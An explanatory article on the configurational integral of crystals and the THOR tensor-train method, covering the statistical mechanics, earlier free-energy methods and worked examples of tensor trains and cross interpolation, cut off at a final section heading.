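# THOR: computing the configurational integrals of crystals with tensor networks

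## What is a configurational integral, and why is it hard to compute?

A crystal's configurational integral is a single number for each temperature and volume. It can be used to calculate the crystal's free energy, its pressure and the temperature at which one crystal structure changes into another. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Truong, Nebgen and colleagues, *Physical Review Materials*, 2025) computes this integral for crystalline copper, argon and tin with THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation), a set of methods that store an enormous array of numbers as a chain of small arrays.

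### From one atom to many

If an atom can move along a line and a spring pulls it back towards x = 0, its potential energy is U(x) = ½κx², where κ is the spring's stiffness. At any temperature above absolute zero, the atom jiggles around x = 0 because its surroundings keep exchanging energy with it. Statistical mechanics gives each position a relative weight, the Boltzmann factor exp(−U/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. At 300 K, kT is about 0.026 eV, so a position where U = 0.1 eV has 2% of the weight of x = 0, compared with 14% at 600 K.

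To turn these weights into probabilities, one divides each by their total. That total is the configurational integral:

Z = ∫ exp(−U(x)/kT) dx

For the spring, the integral is exactly Z = √(2πkT/κ). A softer spring or a higher temperature broadens the peak of the Boltzmann factor and increases Z, so Z roughly measures how much room the atom has to move.

A real atom has three coordinates, and N atoms have 3N. The potential energy now depends on all of them at once, and the integral runs over all of them:

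Z = ∫ … ∫ exp(−U(x₁, y₁, z₁, …, x_N, y_N, z_N)/kT) dx₁ dy₁ dz₁ … dz_N

Each point in this 3N-dimensional space is a complete arrangement of the crystal, with every atom somewhere in particular.

If each atom sat on its own spring, this would still be easy. U would be a sum of terms with one coordinate each, so its exponential would be a product, and Z would split into 3N one-dimensional integrals. But real atoms push and pull on one another, so the energy needed to move atom 1 depends on where atom 2 is, and the integral no longer splits. Physicists have solved a few such coupled systems exactly. For N hard rods of length a on a line of length L, the UC San Diego lecture notes *Classical Interacting Systems* give Z = (L − Na)ᴺ. Each rod behaves as if it had the whole line to itself, minus the total length of the rods. The same approach fails for hard spheres in two or three dimensions, and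 according to the notes, no general method evaluates the integral exactly.

### The partition function, and what "classical" leaves out

Positions are half of the description. The atoms also have momenta, and the full sum over states, the partition function Q, includes both. The momentum half is easy, because the kinetic energy is a sum of separate terms, one for each momentum. As the Abrams Group's *Classical Statistical Mechanics*, course notes from Drexel University, works out, each of the 3N momenta contributes a factor √(2πmkT), where m is the mass of an atom. The result is

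Q = Z / (N! Λ³ᴺ), with Λ = h/√(2πmkT)

where h is Planck's constant. The N! is there because exchanging two identical atoms does not produce a new state. The length Λ, the thermal de Broglie wavelength, is about 1 ångström for a hydrogen atom at room temperature; by the same formula it is about 0.13 ångström for copper. Everything in Q except Z is therefore a formula one can evaluate on a pocket calculator. (Conventions differ: the Drexel notes divide Z by Vᴺ, V being the volume, and the San Diego notes put the N! inside it. The form above is the one in Truong and colleagues' paper.)

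The treatment is classical. Atoms are points with a definite position and momentum, they obey Newton's laws, and electrons matter only through U. Planck's constant appears in Λ, but it cancels from the pressure and the energy. For a gas, the classical treatment is accurate when Λ³ is much smaller than the volume per atom, a condition derived in the University of Cambridge lecture notes *Classical Gases*. That condition is not enough for a crystal. Quantum mechanics allows a crystal's vibrations only certain energies, so at low temperatures the classical formulas overstate how much heat the crystal can store. Truong and colleagues checked their results against molecular dynamics simulations, which follow the atoms' motion in time. Those simulations make the same classical assumption, so agreement between the two cannot reveal this error.

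### What follows from ln Z

The Helmholtz free energy is F = −kT ln Q, that is, −kT ln Z plus the known kinetic part. Other properties come from differentiating ln Z. With β = 1/kT, the internal energy and the pressure are

E = 3N/(2β) − ∂ln Z/∂β

P = (1/β) ∂ln Z/∂V

In the first formula, −∂ln Z/∂β is the average of U over all arrangements, each with its Boltzmann weight, because differentiating exp(−βU) with respect to β brings down a factor −U. For the single spring, this average is kT/2, whatever the stiffness. The second formula gives the pressure as kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. Squeezing a crystal changes ln Z because it changes both the crystal's energy at rest and the stiffness of its springs. Truong and colleagues replace the derivatives with differences. They compute ln Z at two slightly different values of β or V, subtract, divide by the step, and shrink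 the step until the result converges. Computing an energy and a pressure at one temperature and volume thus takes three integrals.

A constant factor in Z drops out of both derivatives, so a method that made every Z too large by the same factor would still get the energy and pressure right, but the free energy wrong.

The free energy is what decides between crystal structures. At a fixed temperature and pressure the stable structure is the one with the lower Gibbs energy, G = F + PV; the PV term accounts for the work of making room for the crystal against the pressure. For tin, which has two solid forms, Truong and colleagues compute

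G = (−(1/β) ln Z + PV)/N

for each form and look for the temperature at which the two values are equal. They can leave out N! and Λ because both forms consist of the same atoms at the same temperature, so those terms cancel in the comparison.

Why should the winner change with temperature at all? Alexandrov and Petsev (2026), in *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys*, the follow-up to the 2025 paper, write the integral in a form that makes this visible. They take out the energy U₀ of the motionless lattice and integrate only over displacements from it:

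Z = exp(−βU₀) ∫ exp(−βΔU(u)) du

where u stands for the displacements of all the atoms and ΔU for the energy they cost. Then −kT ln Z is U₀ minus kT times the logarithm of the vibrational integral. The first term favours whichever structure packs its atoms at the lowest energy. The second favours whichever structure is softer, and it gains weight as the temperature rises.

In a made-up example, structure A has a U₀ that is 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below that of structure B, and B's springs are a fifth softer. With independent springs and no pressure, G_B − G_A per atom is 10 meV − (3/2) kT ln 1.25. This reaches zero near 350 K, so A is stable below that temperature and B above it. If one of the two calculated free energies is off by 1 meV per atom, the predicted transition moves by about 35 K. At 350 K, 1 meV corresponds to an error of only 0.03 in ln Z per atom, so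 a rough estimate of the integral is of little use for finding a phase boundary.

### Where the potential energy comes from

All of this requires U, but calculating U from quantum mechanics for each arrangement of hundreds of atoms takes a great deal of computation. Researchers instead use an interatomic potential, which is a formula or trained model that takes the atoms' positions and returns an approximate energy. *Interatomic potentials* (Müser, Sukhomlinov and Pastewka, 2022) defines it as a function of the positions of the nuclei that approximates the energy of the electrons in their lowest state.

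The simplest kind of potential adds up a contribution from each pair of atoms. The usual example is the Lennard-Jones potential, 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶], where r is the distance between two atoms. The atoms repel strongly when they are close and attract weakly further out, with an energy minimum of depth ε at r ≈ 1.12σ. Two atoms interact differently when a third is nearby, because the electrons rearrange, and a pair potential cannot represent this. Müser and colleagues point out that realistic pair potentials favour close-packed crystals and that the elasticity of metals depends on many-body terms, which a sum over pairs cannot include.

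Three families of many-body potential matter for THOR:

- Tight-binding potentials, in the "second-moment" version that Truong and colleagues used for copper, combine a pair repulsion with an attraction that grows as the square root of the neighbours' summed contributions. Four times as many neighbours bind an atom only twice as strongly.
- Embedded-atom potentials add to the pair terms an energy for placing each atom in the electron density of its neighbours. Alexandrov and Petsev used them for alloys. Tin required a modified version, which also takes account of the angles between bonds; one of tin's two forms has the open structure of diamond, with four nearest neighbours to each atom.
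- Neural-network potentials have no fixed physical formula. A network learns the energy from examples that quantum-mechanical calculations supply. Truong and colleagues used one called HIP-NN for argon.

Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials*, put the typical error of machine-learned potentials at a few to a few tens of meV per atom, often a tenth of the error of traditional formulas. This is comparable to the 10 meV that separated the two structures in the example above, although part of the error cancels in a comparison of two structures of the same element. Even an exact value of Z therefore describes the crystal that the potential defines, which may differ from the real metal. For the same reason, the fair test of an integration method is to compare its result with another calculation that uses the same potential, as Truong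 and colleagues did.

### Why a grid fails

Once U is known, the obvious way to integrate a function of one variable is to evaluate it at n evenly spaced points, multiply each value by the spacing and add up the results. In two dimensions this takes a grid of n² points, and in d dimensions it takes nᵈ. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

Truong and colleagues give an example with 100 variables, enough to describe only 33 atoms, and 100 points for each variable. The grid has 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ points. They estimate that a computer performing 10¹² operations a second would need at least 2 × 10¹⁸⁸ seconds, or about 4.58 × 10¹⁷⁰ times the age of the universe.

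A coarser grid helps less than one might hope. The times below assume ten points per coordinate and, generously, that the computer evaluates the whole Boltzmann factor in a single operation.

| Atoms | Coordinates | Grid points | Time at 10¹² evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10³ | 1 nanosecond |
| 4 | 12 | 10¹² | 1 second |
| 6 | 18 | 10¹⁸ | 12 days |
| 8 | 24 | 10²⁴ | 32,000 years |
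| 10 | 30 | 10³⁰ | 32 billion years |
| 100 | 300 | 10³⁰⁰ | 10²⁸⁸ seconds |

The last row is the example that the Abrams Group's *The Metropolis Monte Carlo Method* uses to dismiss direct numerical integration, but the method is already impractical at ten atoms. Faster hardware helps little because each new atom multiplies the work by a thousand, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only one more atom in the same time. Dimiter Petsev, one of the paper's authors, says in the University of New Mexico's *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025) that the integrals of interest often have thousands of dimensions.

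Nearly all of that work would also be wasted, because the Boltzmann factor of a cold, stiff crystal is a sharp peak around the perfect lattice and practically zero elsewhere. If the peak fills a third of the range of integration along each of 300 coordinates, it fills only 3⁻³⁰⁰ of the box, or about one part in 10¹⁴³. Points chosen at random in the box would in practice never land on it.

Conventional simulations avoid this problem by visiting only the likely arrangements, each about as often as its Boltzmann factor warrants. This is enough to calculate an average such as the mean energy, because the average is a ratio of two integrals and the simulation doesn't need the value of either. Calculating the free energy, however, requires the value of Z itself. Menon, Lysogorskiy and colleagues (2021) note in *Automated free energy calculation from atomistic simulations* that the free energy cannot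 easily be written as an average that a simulation gives directly.

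## How were the free energies of solids computed before?

In 1902 J. Willard Gibbs introduced the partition function to statistical mechanics. It contains an integral that physicists could write down for any crystal but could rarely evaluate. Since then they have either replaced the true potential energy with a simpler one that let them evaluate the integral, or kept the true energy and estimated free-energy differences from samples.

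### Atoms on springs and atoms in cages

The simplest replacement is the Einstein crystal, which takes its name from Einstein's 1907 model of heat capacity. Every atom sits on its own spring of stiffness κ, tied to its lattice site, so the integral is a product of 3N one-spring integrals:

Z = exp(−U₀/kT) (2πkT/κ)^(3N/2)

The Einstein crystal is a crude model of a real crystal, because no single κ can describe both stiff and soft motions. It is still commonly used, but as a reference system whose free energy is known exactly.

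The cell models of the 1930s improved on it by taking the shape of each atom's cage from the real potential. *Range separation*, a 2019 history of liquid-state theory, traces them to Eyring and colleagues and, independently, to Lennard-Jones and Devonshire in 1937. Both groups wanted a theory of liquids. Royall, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023) write in *Colloidal Hard Spheres* that the idea became useful for hard-sphere crystals only in the 1950s.

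The recipe is to hold all atoms but one at their lattice sites, move the remaining atom around, and record its energy φ(r) at each position r. Then

Z ≈ exp(−U₀/kT) v_f^N, with v_f = ∫ exp(−[φ(r) − φ(0)]/kT) dr over one cell

Here v_f is the free volume, roughly the room an atom has inside its cage. A three-dimensional integral replaces the 3N-dimensional one. Lennard-Jones and Devonshire also smeared the neighbours evenly over a sphere, as *The Lennard-Jones-Devonshire cell model revisited* explains. The energy then depends only on the atom's distance from the centre, so the integral becomes one-dimensional.

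In 1950 Kirkwood worked out what this approximation assumes. He wrote the probability of an arrangement as a product of functions, one for each molecule, and looked for the product with the lowest free energy. A first approximate solution reproduced the formula of Lennard-Jones and Devonshire. The cell model therefore treats each atom as moving independently in the average surroundings that the others provide.

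Hard rods on a line show how much this can matter. At an average spacing ℓ, a rod of length a between two fixed neighbours can move a distance ℓ − a either way, so v_f = 2(ℓ − a). For N rods on a line of length L, the exact integral is (L − Na)ᴺ. Each rod in a crystal keeps its place, so this must be divided by the N! possible orders of the rods, which gives [e(ℓ − a)]ᴺ for large N, where e ≈ 2.718. The cell model has 2 in place of e. This factor does not depend on the length of the line, so the model gives the exact pressure, but its free energy is too high by kT ln(e/2), or 0.31 kT per rod. For atoms at 350 K, that would be 9 meV each, and it would cancel in a comparison of two crystal structures only if both had the same error.

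### Coupled springs

The harmonic approximation keeps the coupling between atoms but simplifies the energy. For small displacements u from the lattice sites,

U ≈ U₀ + ½ Σ H_ij u_i u_j

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of U. Its off-diagonal entries describe how moving one atom changes the force on another, which is what the cell models leave out. One then switches to new coordinates along the eigenvectors of H. Each new coordinate is a collective motion of the whole crystal, called a normal mode, and in these coordinates the energy is again a sum of separate springs. Their stiffnesses are the eigenvalues λ of H, so

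Z = exp(−U₀/kT) ∏ √(2πkT/λ)

The product includes only the nonzero eigenvalues. Three eigenvalues are zero because shifting the whole crystal in any direction doesn't change its energy, and a separate calculation accounts for that motion.

Two atoms on a line illustrate the effect of the coupling. A spring of stiffness κ ties each atom to its own site, and a third, equally stiff spring joins the two atoms. The stiffness is κ when the atoms move together, because the joining spring stays unstretched, and 3κ when they move in opposite directions. The exact integral is 2πkT/(√3 κ). In the cage picture, each atom moves with its neighbour held fixed, so its stiffness is 2κ and the integral is 2πkT/(2κ). This is 13% too low because it leaves out the softer motion in which both atoms move the same way.

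The main step in using this formula is finding the eigenvalues of one matrix. For a perfect crystal, the repeating lattice splits that matrix into small blocks, so an ordinary computer can do this quickly. The formula works best at low temperature. Vega, Sanz and colleagues (2009), in *Determination of phase diagrams via computer simulation*, note that it fails near the melting point, where anharmonic effects become important, and for discontinuous potentials such as that of hard spheres.

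A purely harmonic crystal with fixed springs would also never expand on heating. The quasi-harmonic approximation repairs this by recalculating U₀ and every λ at each volume. Differentiating ln Z then gives the pressure:

P = −dU₀/dV − (kT/2) Σ d ln λ/dV

In most crystals the springs soften as the volume grows, so the second term is positive and increases with temperature. It pushes the crystal outwards, which is thermal expansion. One can also replace each mode's classical factor with its quantum counterpart, and so remove the low-temperature error of the classical treatment. What remains missing is the change in stiffness that an atom meets as it swings more widely at a fixed volume. (The self-consistent harmonic approximation, which the later method for alloys builds on, averages the stiffness over the thermal motion.)

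### Monte Carlo and molecular dynamics

Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, took the other route. Working mostly at Los Alamos, later the home of THOR, they dismissed ordinary numerical integration in several hundred dimensions as "evidently impractical". Their test system was 224 hard disks in a plane, which has 448 coordinates. Scattering the disks at random would nearly always make some of them overlap, so they built up a chain of arrangements, each a small change from the last:

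1. Move one particle by a small random amount.
2. Calculate the change in energy, ΔE.
3. If the energy falls, keep the move. If it rises, keep the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise put the particle back.
4. Count the resulting arrangement in the average, even if it is the old one again, and go on to the next particle.

After many moves, each arrangement turns up in proportion to its Boltzmann factor. This is because moves that lower the energy always succeed and moves that raise it succeed only sometimes, and the flows in the two directions between any pair of arrangements are equal exactly when their populations are in the ratio of their Boltzmann factors. A plain average over the chain therefore estimates the thermal average.

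The laboratory's MANIAC computer took about three minutes to move every disk once, and four to five hours to calculate one point on the pressure curve. The average error was about 3%. The results agreed well with cell theory when the disks were tightly packed, but began to differ rather suddenly once the area reached about 1.8 times that of close packing.

Molecular dynamics obtained the same kind of average by following the atoms' motion. The program calculates the force on every atom, uses Newton's laws to advance the positions and velocities by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats. A thermostat, a rule that adds or removes kinetic energy, can hold the temperature steady. In 1957 Alder and Wainwright used molecular dynamics, and Wood and Jacobson used Monte Carlo, to support Kirkwood's surprising suggestion that hard spheres crystallise without any attraction between them.

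Both methods include the coupling between atoms and the anharmonic effects in full. Their results contain statistical noise, which falls only with the square root of the length of the run, so halving the error takes four times as long. Heating a simulated crystal until it changes phase does not reliably locate a phase boundary, because a perfect simulated crystal has no surface at which melting can start. Vega and colleagues report that simulated ice melted about 90 K above the true melting point of the water model. Locating the boundary properly usually requires comparing free energies.

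### Why sampling does not give Z

The rule of Metropolis and colleagues uses only the ratio of two Boltzmann factors, so the simulation runs without Z and doesn't calculate it.

There is, on paper, a way round this. If the atoms can go anywhere in a box of volume V, then

average of exp(+U/kT) = Vᴺ/Z

and the left-hand side is an average over the simulation. But it depends almost entirely on arrangements of very high energy, which a simulation practically never visits, so a run of any realistic length gives a wildly wrong answer. Park, Begušić and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics in continuous space with tensor network methods*, describe the usual alternatives. One is to calculate the free energy relative to a known reference. Another is the Wang–Landau algorithm, which forces the simulation to visit likely and unlikely states equally often. In their test on hard disks, its cost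 grew roughly exponentially with the size of the system.

### Thermodynamic integration and the Frenkel–Ladd method

Suppose system A has a known free energy and system B is the one of interest. Thermodynamic integration mixes their potential energies with a parameter s that runs from 0 to 1:

U_s = (1 − s) U_A + s U_B

Differentiating −kT ln Z with respect to s brings down the energy difference, averaged over the mixed system. Hence

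F_B − F_A = ∫₀¹ ⟨U_B − U_A⟩_s ds

where the angle brackets stand for that average. This is a one-dimensional integral, and a simulation can supply the value at each s. *Nonequilibrium free-energy calculation of phase-boundaries using LAMMPS* (2021) calls the result essentially exact, but computationally very demanding because it takes several such averages. The path from A to B must also avoid phase transitions. In the 1960s Hoover and Ree confined each atom to its own cell and expanded the crystal to a low density, and Vega and colleagues point out that this path does run into one.

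Frenkel and Ladd (1984), in *New Monte Carlo method to compute the free energy*, chose the Einstein crystal as the reference instead. Vega and colleagues call this the standard method for solids and break it into four steps:

- **Step 0.** Calculate the free energy of the independent springs from the closed formula, with the crystal's centre of mass held fixed.
- **Step 1.** Switch on the real interactions while keeping the springs. If the springs are stiff, the atoms hardly leave their sites and the free energy changes by little more than U₀. A simulation of the springs alone gives the small correction, −kT ln⟨exp(−(U − U₀)/kT)⟩. Vega and colleagues advise choosing the stiffness so that this is about 0.02 kT per atom.
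- **Step 2.** Weaken the springs gradually to zero. The free energy changes by −∫⟨U_springs⟩ ds, usually evaluated at ten to twenty values of s.
- **Step 3.** Release the centre of mass, for which there is again a formula.

One can check step 2 by hand on a single coordinate. If the real interaction is a spring of stiffness κ and the added spring has stiffness 9κ, the average of U_springs rises from 0.45 kT to 4.5 kT as the added spring weakens. Its integral over s is ½ kT ln 10, or 1.15 kT. A direct calculation gives the same result, since removing the added spring multiplies Z by √10 and so lowers the free energy by 1.15 kT. In a real crystal the average can change by several orders of magnitude as the springs weaken, so Vega and colleagues change variables to make it smoother. Fixing the centre of mass also helps, because otherwise the whole crystal would drift away from its sites as the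 springs weakened.

The method includes all anharmonic effects, as *Free energy of grain boundary phases* (2018) notes, and it can be very precise. In 1968, Hoover and Ree found that the free energy of a hard-sphere crystal near melting, relative to an ideal gas, was 5.924 ± 0.015 kT per particle. In *Finite-size corrections to the free energies of crystalline solids*, Polson, Trizac and colleagues used the Einstein crystal and extrapolated to an infinite crystal to obtain 5.91889 ± 0.00004 kT. They also corrected an error in how the 1984 paper treated the centre of mass. By their formulas, the error is about 0.05 kT per particle for 216 particles, though it cancels between two structures of the same size. The few empty sites in a real hard-sphere crystal lower the free energy by about 0.003 kT per particle, which is more than the numerical error in the Einstein crystal result.

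### The automated version

Calphy, a software package Menon and colleagues published in 2021, automates most of this. It first runs molecular dynamics to find the crystal's volume and how far the atoms move from their sites, and sets the reference springs to match. Then, in a single run, it changes s continuously from the springs to the real crystal and records the work done.

Unless the change is infinitely slow, some of that work turns into heat. Calphy therefore also runs the change backwards. When the switching is slow enough, both directions waste the same amount, and

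ΔF = ½ (W_forward − W_backward)

cancels it. A second kind of run extends the result to other temperatures. Because Z depends on the energy only through U/kT, weakening all the forces has the same effect on Z as raising the temperature, so one sweep covers a whole range.

For iron at 1000 K, Menon and colleagues found that 3,000 atoms were enough to bring the free energy within 0.01 meV per atom of an infinite crystal's, and that switching over 50 picoseconds gave a precision of 0.1 meV. They calculated that titanium changes from one solid form to another at 1150 K, matching direct simulations with the same potential. The choice of potential mattered far more. Five potentials for silicon gave melting points from below 1400 K to above 2000 K, against a measured 1687 K. Calphy includes only vibrations, so for an alloy it leaves out the entropy of atoms exchanging sites.

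This accuracy still takes a lot of computing. Alexandrov and Petsev ran a Frenkel–Ladd calculation with ten values of s for 65,536 atoms of a nickel–aluminium alloy. The calculation and the simulations that extended it to five temperatures took two hours on 64 processor cores, or about 129 core-hours. Truong and colleagues used Calphy as the reference for tin. Even *JANUS* (2026), which introduces a machine-learned sampler for disordered materials, takes its absolute free energies for pure nickel and chromium from the Frenkel–Ladd method.

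### What had been out of reach

The University of New Mexico's announcement called the configurational integral a 100-year-old challenge, and Truong and colleagues write that physicists had long considered it intractable, both analytically and numerically. This is fair for direct quadrature, which sums over a grid using the full potential. Metropolis and colleagues ruled out that method in 1953, and Alexandrov and Petsev still call the integral's high dimensionality insurmountable for direct quadrature in 2026.

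The free energy of some crystals could already be computed, and ln Z follows from it. The harmonic formula had long given the free energy of cold crystals. Sampling had given it for hard-sphere crystals since the 1960s, with an error that later fell below a ten-thousandth of kT per particle. To be useful, a new way of computing the integral should be more accurate than the quasi-harmonic formula, which takes little computation, or faster than thermodynamic integration, which is already accurate.

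## How does a tensor train turn one huge integral into many small sums?

Summing the Boltzmann factor point by point over a grid fails because the grid has far too many points. A tensor train keeps the grid but rearranges the sum so that a computer has to evaluate the factor at only a tiny share of them. The rearrangement is easiest to see with two coordinates.

### Sums of products

Take a function f(x, y) and a grid with n values of x and n values of y. The function's values on the grid form a matrix with n rows and n columns. To approximate the double integral, one multiplies each entry by a weight for its row and a weight for its column (in the simplest rule, both are the grid spacing) and adds up all n² results. If f happens to be a product g(x)h(y), the double sum splits in two:

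Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ g(xᵢ) h(yⱼ) = [Σᵢ wᵢ g(xᵢ)] × [Σⱼ wⱼ h(yⱼ)]

With 100 points in each direction, the left-hand side requires 10,000 function values and the right-hand side requires 200. For k variables with n points each, the number falls from nᵏ to kn, as Erpenbeck, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Tensor Train Continuous Time Solver for Quantum Impurity Models*, which applies tensor trains to electrons in an impurity atom.

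A Boltzmann factor is a plain product only if the coordinates are independent. The next best thing is a sum of r products:

f(x, y) = g₁(x)h₁(y) + g₂(x)h₂(y) + … + g_r(x)h_r(y)

The double sum then becomes r pairs of single sums. The smallest r that reproduces the matrix exactly is its rank.

The number of products needed to approximate a Boltzmann factor depends on how strongly the atoms are coupled. The two atoms on a line with three springs of stiffness κ, one of which joins them, have the Boltzmann factor exp(−βκ(x² − xy + y²)). The xy term prevents this from splitting into a function of x times a function of y. As a power series, exp(βκxy) is 1 + βκxy + (βκxy)²/2 + …, an infinite sum of products, so no finite rank is exact. The best approximation with r products has a relative root-mean-square error of (2 − √3)ʳ, or about 0.268ʳ, which is 27% for one product, 7% for two, 2% for three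 and 0.5% for four. If the joining spring is ten times stiffer, 0.268 becomes 0.64, and an error below 1% takes eleven products instead of four. Temperature doesn't change the number of products needed, because cooling the pair shrinks the peak but keeps its shape.

### The train

With d coordinates, the grid values form a tensor F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d), where i₁ is the number of the grid point along the first coordinate, and so on. Oseledets (2011), in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*, writes it as

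F(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) ≈ G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) … G_d(i_d)

Each G_k(i_k) is a small matrix with r_{k−1} rows and r_k columns. Coordinate k has n of these matrices, one for each grid point, and together they make up its core. An entry of F is the product, in order, of one matrix from each core, with the index i_k selecting the matrix from core k. The matrices in the first core are single rows and those in the last are single columns, so the product is one number.

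The name comes from the usual diagram, in which the cores look like linked carriages. The sizes of the links, r₁ to r_{d−1}, are the TT ranks. If every rank is 1, each matrix is a single number and the train is a plain product of numbers.

A link can carry information along the chain. The function x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d, for example, is a train of rank two:

```
(1  x₁)  ×  | 1  x₂ |  ×  | 1  x₃ |  × … ×  | x_d |
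            | 0   1 |     | 0   1 |         |  1  |
```

After k coordinates, the product is the row (1, x₁ + … + x_k), whose second entry is the running total. Writing the same function as a sum of plain products takes d terms.

The rank that a function needs at a given link is the rank of an enormous matrix of the function's values. The matrix has one row for each combination of the coordinates to the left of the link and one column for each combination of those to the right. Oseledets proved that a train exists whose TT ranks are no larger than the ranks of these matrices. A TT rank therefore measures how strongly the coordinates on the two sides of a link depend on each other.

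The order of the coordinates matters for the same reason. Suppose ten separate pairs of coupled atoms lie on a line, and each pair alone needs rank two. If partners sit next to each other in the chain, no link needs a rank above two, but if the left half of the chain holds one atom from each pair and the right half holds their partners, the middle link needs rank 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a three-dimensional crystal, every atom has neighbours on all sides, so no order can keep all neighbours adjacent in the chain.

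Quantum physicists used the tensor train format long before mathematicians did, under the name matrix product state, for chains of interacting spins. *Parallel cross interpolation for high–precision calculation of high–dimensional integrals* (Dolgov and Savostyanov, 2019) describes the tensor train as a rediscovery of that format in numerical linear algebra. Physicists call the TT rank the "bond dimension", according to a table of equivalent terms in *Low-Rank Tensor Networks for Dimensionality Reduction and Large-Scale Optimization Problems* (Cichocki, Lee and colleagues, 2016). Misguich (2026), in *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks*, explains that for many one-dimensional systems with short-range forces, the rank needed for the lowest-energy state does not grow with the length of the chain. In two and three dimensions the rank generally grows with the size of the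 system, and physicists often use other kinds of network.

### Adding up the grid

Once a function is in this form, its weighted sum over the whole grid is easy to compute. Each index appears in only one core, so the sum over that index can move inside the product:

Σ w_{i₁} … w_{i_d} F(i₁, …, i_d) ≈ Γ₁ Γ₂ … Γ_d, where Γ_k = Σᵢ wᵢ G_k(i)

Each Γ_k is a one-dimensional sum of n small matrices. Multiplying the d resulting matrices gives the integral, and the work grows as dnr² instead of nᵈ.

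For copper, Truong and colleagues ran molecular dynamics on a block of 4 × 4 × 4 unit cells, which has 256 atoms and therefore 768 coordinates. With 50 points for each coordinate, the full grid has 50⁷⁶⁸ entries, or about 10¹³⁰⁵. A tensor train of rank two has 153,400 numbers, with 50 × 2 × 2 in each of its 766 inner cores and 50 × 2 in each of its two end cores. Summing over the grid then takes about 157,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in less than a millisecond.

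| TT rank | Numbers to store | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,400 | 0.3 MB |
| 2 | 153,400 | 1.2 MB |
| 10 | 3.8 million | 31 MB |
| 100 | 383 million | 3.1 GB |

So even a rank of 100 would fit on a laptop. The difficulty is in finding the cores.

### Finding the cores from every entry

Oseledets's TT-SVD algorithm reliably computes the cores when the whole tensor is available. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each a column times a row, in order of decreasing size. The sizes are the singular values, and keeping the r largest terms gives the best approximation of rank r. TT-SVD first applies the SVD to the tensor arranged as a matrix, with the first coordinate indexing the rows and all the others indexing the columns. It stores the row factors as the first core, reshapes what is left so that the second coordinate joins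 the rows, and applies the SVD again. It repeats these steps until it has a core for every coordinate.

The overall error is at most √(d − 1) times that of the best train with the same ranks, or about 28 times for 768 coordinates. But the method has to read the entire tensor. The page *TT-SVD Algorithm* on tensornetwork.org recommends it only for tensors that fit in memory, which rules out one with 10¹³⁰⁵ entries.

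### Rebuilding a matrix from a few rows and columns

Cross interpolation reads a few complete rows and columns of a matrix and infers the rest. Let C be r chosen columns of a matrix A, R be r chosen rows, and U the inverse of the small r × r matrix where they intersect. Then

A ≈ C U R

The formula is always exact on the chosen rows and columns. If A has rank r and the intersection is invertible, the formula is exact everywhere.

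With one row and one column, the intersection is a single entry, the pivot. To estimate any other entry, one multiplies the number in its row of the chosen column by the number in its column of the chosen row, and divides by the pivot. Here are two matrices to try it on:

```
A =  2  4  2        B =  4  4  1
     4  8  4             4  8  4
     2  4  2             1  4  4
```

The rows stand for three positions of one atom: a step to the left of its site, at the site, and a step to the right. The columns stand for the same positions of another atom. In A the atoms do not interact. In B they are the two spring-coupled atoms from before, at a temperature where moving one of them by a step halves the Boltzmann factor. (All the factors are multiplied by eight to avoid fractions.)

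In A, with the 8 in the centre as the pivot, the estimate for the top left corner is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, which is correct. The estimates for all the other entries are correct too, and any other pivot would work as well. The sum of all nine entries is the total of the pivot's column times the total of its row, divided by the pivot, which correctly gives 16 × 16 / 8 = 32.

B has the same middle row and column, so the cross through its centre gives the same nine numbers as before, but this time all four corners are wrong. Where both atoms have moved the same way, the estimate is 2 instead of 4, and where they have moved in opposite directions, it is 2 instead of 1. These errors partly cancel, so the estimated sum is 32 instead of 34, an error of only 6%. If the pivot had been the 1 in the top right corner, the estimated sum would have been 9 × 9 / 1 = 81.

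Adding a second row and column can make the result better or worse. The first two rows and first two columns of B reproduce every entry except the bottom right, which comes out as 2.5 instead of 4, and the sum is 32.5. The first two rows and last two columns give −2 instead of 1 for the bottom left entry. A Boltzmann factor cannot be negative, and the sum of 31 is less accurate than the one from a single cross through the centre.

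### The maximum-volume rule

The better choice of rows and columns is the one whose intersection has the larger determinant. The determinant is 4 × 8 − 4 × 4 = 16 for the first two rows and columns, and 4 × 4 − 1 × 8 = 8 for the choice that produced the −2. In this small case, the error in the missing entry equals the determinant of B, which is 24, divided by the determinant of the intersection, so the errors are 1.5 and 3.

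Goreinov, Tyrtyshnikov and Zamarashkin developed the theory of such approximations in the 1990s. The general rule from this work is to choose the rows and columns whose intersection has the largest volume, which is the absolute value of its determinant. For a single row and column, this means putting the pivot at the entry largest in absolute value.

Savostyanov (2014) states in *Quasioptimality of maximum–volume cross interpolation of tensors* that, under this rule, no entry is wrong by more than r + 1 times the largest singular value that a rank-r approximation must leave out. The singular values of B are 12.4, 3.0 and 0.65, so the limits are 6.0 for one cross and 1.9 for two. The actual errors above were 2 and 1.5.

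Finding the intersection with the largest volume is NP-hard, and no known fast method always finds it in large matrices, so programs use one with a large volume instead. A common search starts from a random entry, moves to the entry with the largest error in its column, then to the one with the largest error in that row, and repeats until no entry in the current row or column has a larger error. Dolgov and Savostyanov use this search but warn that it cannot guarantee accuracy because it never checks most of the matrix.

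### From crosses to a train

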